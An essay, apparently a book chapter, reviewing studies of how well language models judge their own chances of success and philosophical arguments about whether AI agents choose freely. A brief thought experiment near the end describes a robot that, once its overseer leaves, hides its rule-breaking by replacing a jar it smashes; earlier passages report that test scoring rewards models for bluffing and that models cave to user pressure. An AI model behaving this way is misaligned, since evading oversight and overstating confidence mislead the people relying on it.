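Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

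The researchers also had the models answer open questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and then asked them how likely a proposed answer was to be true. The models could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, although they tended to rate their own answers as plausible. They did better when first shown several other answers they had given to the same question, perhaps because this showed them alternatives.

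In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added a component to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the component could also partly distinguish the programming and arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities for these questions were badly calibrated. Its estimates rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer or a useful hint.

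To test whether this component had only learned which questions are hard for everybody, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small. Most of a model's ability to predict its success may therefore come from general information about difficulty. The same could be true of people. A student can predict that she will fail a question on quantum field theory because she knows the subject is hard, without examining her own mind.

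### People and models on the same questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of question. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess when that person would die. The models also had to estimate the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers could check these estimates against official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models were 34.2 per cent confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. Within 20 years, they were 80.5 per cent confident, and the true probability was 92.0 per cent.

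The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task. Their confidence averaged 53.5 per cent and their scores 54.2 per cent, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 per cent for the six chat models. This is good evidence that a machine can be well calibrated on average, at least when a question's difficulty is fairly obvious.

No people took these tests, so the results don't show whether models do better than people. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. Both groups predicted the results of American football games and the Oscar winners, identified quick sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, they estimated their total score before and after the main round, with no feedback in between. The table shows average results from two of these studies.

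| | Actual score | Prediction before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

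Gemini identified about one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had identified more than 14. People did much better on that task, and their estimates improved slightly once they had done it. Their predictions on the trivia questions look well calibrated only because some people's overestimates cancelled out others' underestimates. The typical person's prediction was off by about 3.5 questions, compared with about 2.2 for Claude Sonnet. Afterwards, people thought they had got 9.7 questions right, although guessing at random would have got them 11.

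*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university summary of the research by Bittel, goes too far in saying that only people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both studies it took part in, and Claude Sonnet's improved in one of them. But ChatGPT's and Gemini's often got worse, while people's never got significantly worse.

Across all five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their total scores were more accurate than people's in 13 comparisons, less accurate in seven and about equal in four. The chatbots were also at least as good as people at discrimination in most comparisons, although neither was very good. On the trivia questions in the table, Claude Sonnet's discrimination was 0.65. People's was 0.50 when the researchers pooled all the answers, so their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

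I think these results support the modest conclusion that the chatbots of 2023 to early 2025 judged themselves about as well as ordinary people did on short tasks, and sometimes better. Cash and colleagues point out that they compared average people with some of the best chatbots available. Experts may judge themselves much better in their own fields. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both experts and models were more often right when they were more confident. But the experts stated their confidence, while the researchers computed the models' confidence from probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how confident the models would have said they were.

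### Estimates on longer tasks

A model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as searching files and running programs, and one early mistake can ruin the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling apart the tasks they would complete and those they would fail. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

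The researchers then tested whether the models would learn from their results. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one, and told it the outcome of every job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective and was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, which increased its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

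All the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were approximately rational given these predictions, so bad self-evaluation seems to have reduced their earnings more than bad decision-making did. Sonnet earned more mainly because it accepted fewer jobs, not because it got better at telling which ones it could do. The researchers had turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment so that the models couldn't solve a task before making a prediction.

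In a third experiment, which used longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. Reasoning models estimated their chances no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they went on to fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs and newer models. One agent did the repair, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimates were far too high even when the second agent could read the finished repair:

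| | Actual success rate | Average estimate after reading the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58. It was slightly better when the second agent saw only the task and the existing code, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent that hadn't seen the finished repair correctly identified a missing technical detail as the biggest risk and gave the repair a 45 per cent chance of success. An agent that had seen it gave it 82 per cent, and the repair failed.

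More doubt didn't necessarily help either. When agents looked at unfinished repairs, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters. But it fell nearly as much for repairs that failed as for those that succeeded.

Results from later in 2026 are similar. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, from descriptions alone, their chances of completing tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined long research tasks and concluded that uncertainty early in a task can't predict whether the agent will fail.

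This may be partly because an agent can recover from a bad start. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should match its chance of eventually succeeding, given everything that has happened so far, and not whether its current step is correct. This is because several next steps may be good, and one that looks harmless may lead nowhere.

It isn't clear that people would do better. Barkan and colleagues had no human results to compare with, because having people do hundreds of long programming tasks would have been expensive. METR's programmers were badly wrong about how AI tools affected their speed, but judging speed is different from judging whether they would finish a task successfully.

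### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a tiny chance of being right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is uncertain. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be teaching them to bluff, as some exams teach students to.

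A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). If a wrong answer costs three points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how their main tests treat uncertainty, because adding a few separate tests for made-up answers wouldn't remove the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument. It found one popular test that gives partial credit for uncertainty, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with minor fabrications.

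This argument explains why a model guesses, but it does less to explain why the model says it is 95 per cent sure, since a student who guesses in an exam usually knows that she is guessing. Michael and colleagues suggest that if the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, models will learn to express more confidence.

If developers want honest percentages, they can reward those directly. Suppose a model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its penalty is (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. This is known as the Brier score. If its real chance of being right is p, its average penalty is

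p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence, so it scores best on average by setting c equal to p, neither overstating nor understating its chances. This rewards a model for reporting whatever it can work out about its chances, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can work out much.

People face mixed incentives too. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, but a job applicant who admits that she might fail may not get the job. But developers can retrain a model more thoroughly than anyone can retrain a person, by choosing what to reward over a very large number of training examples.

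### Logs, reruns and copies

The navigation program in the earlier example had no information about how often its arrival times were right, but a programmer could easily add it. If the program recorded every estimate and every actual arrival, it could detect that drivers usually arrived ten minutes later than predicted in heavy rain, and correct its next estimate. People can keep such records but rarely do for everyday judgements, and memory is a poor substitute. A machine that could study its recorded past states, as Minsky suggested, could also look for what its failures had in common.

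Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction, based on past successes and failures, reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence and its success rate from 42 points to one. But the model was poor at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, so the corrected estimates were probably close to 35 per cent for nearly every task. A manager could use them to estimate how many repairs would fail, but would learn very little about which ones.

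A record can also go out of date when developers update the model or give it a new kind of work. A model may also not use the record well. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models had access to all their earlier failures and still predicted success too often.

Machines have a clearer advantage in that they can repeat a task from the same starting point. An engineer can restore the files, erase the first attempt and run the model 100 times. If it succeeds 30 times, its chance of success on that task is about 30 per cent, whatever it estimated beforehand. A person remembers her first attempt, so her second is a different test. For this reason, METR's programmers couldn't do the same task both with and without AI tools, but an engineer could run a model both ways.

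These repeats establish a success rate only if someone can check the results. Otherwise they show only how consistent the model's answers are. Repeating a task may also be impossible when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or making an investment.

Copies of a model can check one another's work, but they may share blind spots. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three different models to predict whether repairs would succeed, all three agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks. Only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more.

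Giving the second copy a different job can help. Kaddour and colleagues told some agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one case, an ordinary reviewer had given a repair an 85 per cent chance, but an agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25 per cent. The repair failed. The instruction seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell good repairs from bad ones, though the evidence was weak. It just lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad repairs alike. Similarly, asking people to consider why they might be wrong tends to reduce their overconfidence.

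Researchers can read a model's activations in far more detail than a person's brain activity, so a probe might detect uncertainty that a model doesn't express. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports recent work suggesting that models' apparent overconfidence is partly a failure to communicate their uncertainty. If so, developers may be able to make models' stated confidence more accurate without giving them new knowledge. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were significantly less overconfident when researchers asked for their confidence before asking separately for the answer.

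But a model can't necessarily use a probe's estimate of its chances. A thermometer can show that a patient has a fever before she feels ill, but she learns of it only when someone reads the thermometer. An engineer with a probe, a log and 100 reruns may know a model's chances of success very well while the model still outputs "95 per cent". The model can use the engineer's information if it is put in the prompt, but it then gets that information the same way an outsider would.

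A machine that consults its own log before accepting a job could judge its chances well enough for many purposes, and better than most people could, if it had done many similar jobs and could check the results. On an unfamiliar task it would have to rely on its own judgement, and present models are usually too optimistic.

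## Language-model agents that seem to others to choose freely

Someone watching an AI agent usually sees what it does but not its code, its logs or its estimates of its own chances. She may conclude that it chooses freely, meaning roughly that it could have done otherwise and that the choice was its own. Her belief could be false even if the agent has no beliefs about itself, so a machine could seem free to people without seeming free to itself.

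### Turing's two ways out

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk, Alan Turing argued that a large enough computer could imitate a brain if the brain is a machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate. But he saw a difficulty, because behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a program completely determines what a computer does.

Turing thought the feeling of free will might be an illusion, in which case the computer need not lack anything that people have. The alternative was that people really have free will but nobody can tell this from their behaviour, in which case even a perfect imitation would be "a mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between the two. In both cases, though, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, because people appear to have it.

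A compatibilist can also say that free will is real and that behaviour is fairly good evidence of it, since we can often see whether someone changes her plans when she has a reason to. On this view, a machine that responded to reasons in the same way would not merely seem to choose freely.

Turing then asked how to make a machine appear free. One method is to let its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, because nobody knows how to predict them. He added that this isn't necessary, since it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In a 1948 report, he had suggested using the digits of pi instead of dice.

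The physicist Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, describes a clockwork version of an agent that seems to choose freely. A fairground figure pours a cup of tea whenever someone inserts a coin, and a hidden lever decides whether it drinks. One wheel flips the lever every time, and a second flips it every seventh time. The figure therefore drinks every other cup, except that on every seventh coin the two flips cancel out and it repeats its previous action. An engineer who can see the wheels can predict whether it will drink each cup, but a visitor would need a while to work out the pattern. With ten wheels that each have ten settings, the mechanism would have ten billion internal states, and the visitor would probably never work it out.

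Nobody thinks that this figure has free will, however unpredictable it becomes. Turing seems to have agreed that unpredictability isn't enough. In 1950 he wrote that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase himself.

### Surprise as a sign of freedom

Turing was more impressed by machines that surprise us in interesting ways. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what its program orders. But the programmer may not know what those orders will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that it had originated something. He compared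 such a machine to a pupil who does something his teacher never taught him.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot bases her interpretation of Turing's view of free will on remarks like these. Turing had called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot thinks he saw free will the same way. On this view, something has free will if and only if it appears to have free will to normal people in normal conditions.

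Proudfoot argues that an action can be free even if every step that led to it was determined, just as a door can be red even though none of its particles has a colour. Roughly speaking, a door is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light.

Another Turing scholar, Jack Copeland, reads Turing as saying that a deterministic machine's appearance of free will is a sham. The wording of the talk favours Proudfoot's reading, because Turing used "sham" only for the case in which people have a free will that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Her interpretation is plausible, but it goes beyond what Turing wrote, because he applied the idea of an emotional concept to intelligence and she extends it to free will.

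The theory that free will depends on how an agent seems to others, as colour depends on how things look, has a problem. A door still looks red after we learn the physics of paint, but Turing thought that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop regarding what it does as thinking. Minsky said something similar about volition and machines. The same machine could therefore seem free to a user but not to its engineer.

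Proudfoot answers that the normal observer is like the teacher in Turing's plans for educating a machine, whom Turing wanted to keep ignorant of the machine's inner workings. It is unclear why someone who knows less should be a better judge. Daylight counts as normal for judging colours partly because it lets us tell them apart, whereas the teacher lacks information that seems relevant.

### List's three conditions

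The philosopher List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which he revised in 2025, proposes a test that depends less on first impressions. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
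3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes these criteria from how we ordinarily judge people. A court distinguishes a planned crime from harm someone caused while sleepwalking, but it doesn't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or chose her own character.

Whether language models have beliefs is debatable, since they can give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies that a system trained only to predict text could develop states that work like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened.

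List argues that even a deterministic program can meet the condition about alternative possibilities, depending on the level at which we describe it. Suppose we know only that the delivery robot has a full battery, both corridors are open and it wants to reach a certain desk. Some exact states of its program that fit this description would lead it left, and others would lead it right. So both turns are possible given the description, although only one is possible given the exact state. List argues that the less detailed description is the relevant one if goals and choices best explain the robot's behaviour.

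An incompatibilist will reply that the robot is always in one exact state, and that leaving that state out of the description doesn't create any possibilities. A die also has six possible results if we leave out how it was thrown. List can accept this without saying that the die has free will, because a die has no goals and fails the other conditions. But someone who found McCarthy's "can" too weak will probably object to List's possibilities for the same reason.

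Causal control requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the intention, and that it would have acted the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote yes, his intention meets both conditions. The exact pattern of activity in his neurons fails the first, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

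List does not require a free choice to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, just as Lloyd's wife could predict Lloyd's lunch, but the choice is still his. People are often predictable because others understand their reasons for acting. Something can also be unpredictable without acting for reasons, as a roulette wheel is.

McCarthy thought that chess programs have a simple kind of free will, but List disagrees. We can describe a chess program as choosing the move it likes best, or as following a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. List thinks the second description explains the program equally well, and that we shouldn't ascribe free will to a system unless treating it as a choosing agent explains it better. His first draft required more, that we be unable to explain the system without treating it as a choosing agent.

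List's chess example is less clear than he suggests. Someone playing against a strong program can't calculate the rule in her head, so she will do better by asking what the program is trying to achieve. His test therefore seems to give different results for different explainers. If researchers learned to explain everything a language model does without mentioning goals, it would be odd to say that the model had thereby lost its free will. List can partly avoid this problem because he treats a good explanation as evidence that a system has free will, not necessarily as what makes it free.

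### A Minecraft player with goals

The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela thinks some existing agents meet all three conditions. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) considers systems that combine a language model with memory and components for planning and acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined an agent called Voyager and fictional killer drones called Spitenik.

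Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore, collect materials and make things. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), Voyager uses the language model GPT-4 and keeps a library of learned skills, which it uses to solve new tasks without human help.

Suppose Voyager sets out to make a stone pickaxe, finds that it has no stone, and goes looking for some. Someone who knows its goal can predict the search, but someone who has only the billions of numbers inside GPT-4 can't in practice predict it without running the model. If Voyager had been trying to build a shelter instead, it would have used the same materials differently. It therefore seems to have a goal, several possible actions, and some control over which it takes.

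In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela says that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will". The Debrief quotes him saying we need to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. He calls this free will "functional", and people judge it by observing the system from outside. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), which used two OpenAI models and two Claude models, reaches a similar conclusion about language models themselves.

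Martela's drones are fictional, so they can illustrate the conditions but can't show that any real drone meets them. His only evidence from a real system is Voyager, and it is good evidence that describing Voyager in terms of goals is useful. Whether that amounts to free will depends on the definition. Someone who thinks free will requires experience could accept everything Martela says about Voyager's behavior and still deny that it has free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a related criticism of List by distinguishing functional autonomy from free will.

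### Goals that someone else supplied

Voyager may have chosen to look for stone, but its designers chose its long-term goal in the game, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see such machines as collaborating with people, who start, supervise and manage what the machines do.

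List answers that a system can have free will while it is active, even if it does nothing until someone prompts it, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody specified in advance. This answers the objection that machines wait for instructions, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about goals, because someone else decided that the drone should guard the coast.

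A defender of Voyager could say that people don't choose their original goals either. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering discusses the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that people aren't ultimately responsible for who they are, because what they started with came from their genes, their parents and other things outside their control. That seems right, but people can later question what they were given. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can decide at 20 that she doesn't want to be one. Voyager can abandon a pickaxe, but it shows no sign of ever considering whether diverse things are worth discovering.

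*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) describes reflective self-consciousness, the capacity to make up one's own mind about what to believe and do, which language-model agents seem to lack. If someone asks whether you believe a food truck is closed, you normally look at the truck rather than into your own mind, and settling whether it is closed also settles what you believe. Rousse thinks wants can work similarly. Someone may want to learn the drums because she judges that playing them is worthwhile, and the want would weaken if she changed that judgement.

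This differs from observing oneself accurately. A person who says "I'm going to lose my temper" is predicting her behaviour as an outsider might, whereas a person who promises to stay calm is making a commitment. A language model that predicted its own answers perfectly would not be making a commitment by doing so.

Rousse argues that to make up its own mind, a system would have to keep its commitments over time, notice when they conflict with each other or with the evidence, and revise them because they turned out to be wrong. It would also have to care about getting things right. He thinks current language models don't meet these conditions, and points out that they often accept a user's correction even when their original answer was right. Nothing bad seems to happen to Voyager if it never finds a diamond. Rousse suggests that a system without experience would have nothing at stake, and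 so could not "give a damn" about being wrong or wronged.

Wu's experiments partly support Rousse, because the typical model resisted false claims about its choice but usually changed its mind when Wu pressed it to.

Rousse claims that a model that says "I was mistaken" isn't really withdrawing a commitment. This is harder to test, because a system that was withdrawing one would say the same thing. Later behaviour would be better evidence. If someone corrects an agent on Monday, we can see whether it acts on the correction on Friday, in a different task and without a reminder. Rousse says that a model normally doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into the next. Developers can change this by giving agents a lasting memory, so this part of his objection may weaken. The objection that the agent has no stake in the outcome would remain.

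### When people ascribe free will to machines

List cites a 2024 study by Astobiza which suggests that people are generally reluctant to say that machines have free will. According to *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Shepherd found in 2015 that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume that the robots are conscious, and Nahmias and colleagues found in 2019 that such judgements depend on emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.

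If these results are right, an agent could meet all of List's conditions and still not seem free to most people. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. The results are also awkward for Proudfoot's account. If normal people deny free will to any machine they consider unconscious, then by her definition such a machine doesn't have free will, however often it surprises them.

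If regret makes a machine seem freer, developers could make an agent seem freer by training it to talk about its regrets, without changing how it chooses. Proudfoot could reply that conditions aren't normal when someone is trying to mislead the observer. But an agent might also pick up this way of talking from human writing, without anyone intending to mislead.

The studies by Shepherd and by Nahmias and colleagues predate the conversational agents that many people now use. Someone who has worked with one for months might judge it differently from someone thinking about robots in general.

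Hadley proposes a different explanation of why people see something as free. He imagines that an alien in a spacesuit lands on Earth, and asks how we could find out whether it is a free agent or an automaton. Like Lloyd, he thinks its answers would prove little. He would instead challenge it to do something rare that has no apparent value to it, much like asking a right-handed person to sign with her left hand. If challenges change its behaviour, we will conclude that it could have done otherwise.

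He then describes a deterministic program that would pass. It weighs goals such as satisfying hunger, being polite and "independence", which it satisfies by responding to challenges. It usually signs with its right hand because that is easier, but when someone challenges it, the goal of independence leads it to use its left. Hadley predicts that people will perceive a program with this goal as free and one without it as unfree. He suggests testing this with cartoon characters, whose appearance and behaviour an animator can vary separately, but he doesn't report doing so.

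Language models pass Hadley's test too easily. If a user challenges a model to prove its freedom by answering in rhyme, it will probably answer in rhyme, but it would also do so if she told it to, so the test can't distinguish independence from obedience. People can also fail the test without seeming less free, since someone who refuses to hold her hand near a flame just to prove a point has made a good choice.

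### Asking the model

Researchers seem to have studied what people say about machines' free will more than how language models answer questions about their own. There is little evidence on how much a model's answer depends on its training or on the wording of the question, but both probably matter a great deal. Models learn from text written by people who insist that they have free will and by people who insist that nobody does. A model playing a robot in a novel will presumably answer differently from one helping with computer science homework.

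Models' reports about themselves are so unreliable that even a consistent answer would not show much. Researchers could usefully ask the same model in many different ways whether it chooses freely, before and after its developers train it to talk about itself. They could also vary how the model makes decisions, for example by having it compare several options in one condition and follow a fixed rule in another. If the model claimed to choose freely in both conditions, it probably wouldn't be reporting how it decides.

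Most users will hear only one fluent answer. A model trained to say "yes, I choose freely" may seem freer to them than the same model trained to say no, even if both recommend the same restaurants for the same reasons.

### Seeming freer than a person

Someone who says that a machine seems freer than a person could mean several things. The essay on Reducing Suffering describes a robot called Willy that helps to tell them apart. Willy can greet the experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward:

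reward = w₁ × greetings + w₂ × bunny smiles + w₃ × smashing noise

Each morning, Willy draws new weights between 0 and 1, which work a little like moods. On day 1 they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and on day 2 they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The experimenter dislikes what happens on day 2, so she later rewrites the formula to subtract at least 10 points for each scolding that Willy expects. The last row shows what the day 2 scores would be under the new formula if Willy expected one scolding for breaking the jar.

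| | Greet the experimenter | Feed the bunny | Break the jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Day 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | **1.50** |
| Day 2 with the new formula | 0.25 | **0.60** | −8.50 or lower |

A visitor who doesn't know the weights can't predict what Willy will do. But the weights are pseudorandom, meaning that a program calculates them from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who uses the same seed will get the same weights. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance too, typically using pseudorandom numbers, so a user may find a model harder to predict than a colleague she has known for years. The model's makers, however, can copy it, reuse the seed and see in advance what it will say, apart from small differences between runs that hardware can cause, and nobody can do this with a person. In this sense a present system can seem freer than a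 person to its users while being much less free with respect to its makers.

McCarthy's ordering will rarely settle whether a person or a machine is freer overall, but within a narrow task, a language model can often consider *more options* than a person can. It can draft 50 replies to a letter in the time a person needs for one, and in languages that person doesn't speak. Outside such tasks, it usually has far fewer options. Voyager can act only within Minecraft, and an agent in an office has only the tools and permissions someone has given it. According to the same essay, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls suggests that choosing from a more limited set by a simple procedure should count as less free.

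Machines may look better than people at controlling their impulses. A language model doesn't get hungry or tired, and it can answer the same rude question as politely the hundredth time as the first. But this is only self-control if the model has an impulse to be rude and overcomes it. Someone who dislikes wine doesn't show self-control by refusing a glass. Willy also stops breaking jars once the formula changes, which might seem like learned restraint, but when the experimenter leaves for a conference, Willy works out that she is unlikely to notice, buys a replacement jar and smashes the old one.

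Language models also give in when users press them, which looks much like poor self-control. Rousse thinks that developers encourage this by rewarding deference during training. People give in to pressure too, but many would resist it better than most of the models Wu tested. Present systems are less affected by fatigue and irritation than people are, perhaps because they have none, but they are often easier to persuade.

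The greatest advantage of machines might seem to be the power to change their own goals. People can change theirs only slowly and with uncertain results, for example by moving away from old friends or practising a new habit for years. A program that could rewrite its own code might change its goals in a second. It would still use its old goals to choose new ones, so it would not be the ultimate source of its goals, but it would have more control over itself than people do.

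Present language models don't normally have this power. Training largely fixes how they work, and an agent that saves notes or skills for later adds to what it knows and can do, usually without changing its goals. Other people can change those goals very easily. Willy didn't decide to dislike scolding, because the experimenter added that to its formula on day 5. Around 1951, Turing noticed a subtler way to control a machine. He suggested giving a learning machine a tape of random digits to use in its choices, and saw that an experimenter could fake some of the digits to make it develop in a certain way. If ten yes-or-no choices mattered and the digits were random, about one machine in 1,024 would make all ten choices as the experimenter wanted.

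Parents and employers influence a person's goals, but they can't restore her to an earlier version of herself when they dislike the result. Developers can do this with a model, and can also retrain it or run many copies at once. Rousse points out that this breaks up the continuous life we normally assume when we hold someone to her word. If one copy of a model makes a promise and its developers retrain it the next day, it is unclear who, if anyone, still has to keep it.

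People who can rerun a model also have more control over what it appears to choose. For example, an engineer might ask an agent for a plan 100 times, with a different seed each time, and send her client the one she likes best. The engineer chose the plan, even if the agent chose every step in it. The client, who doesn't know about the other 99 plans, may well give the agent all the credit.
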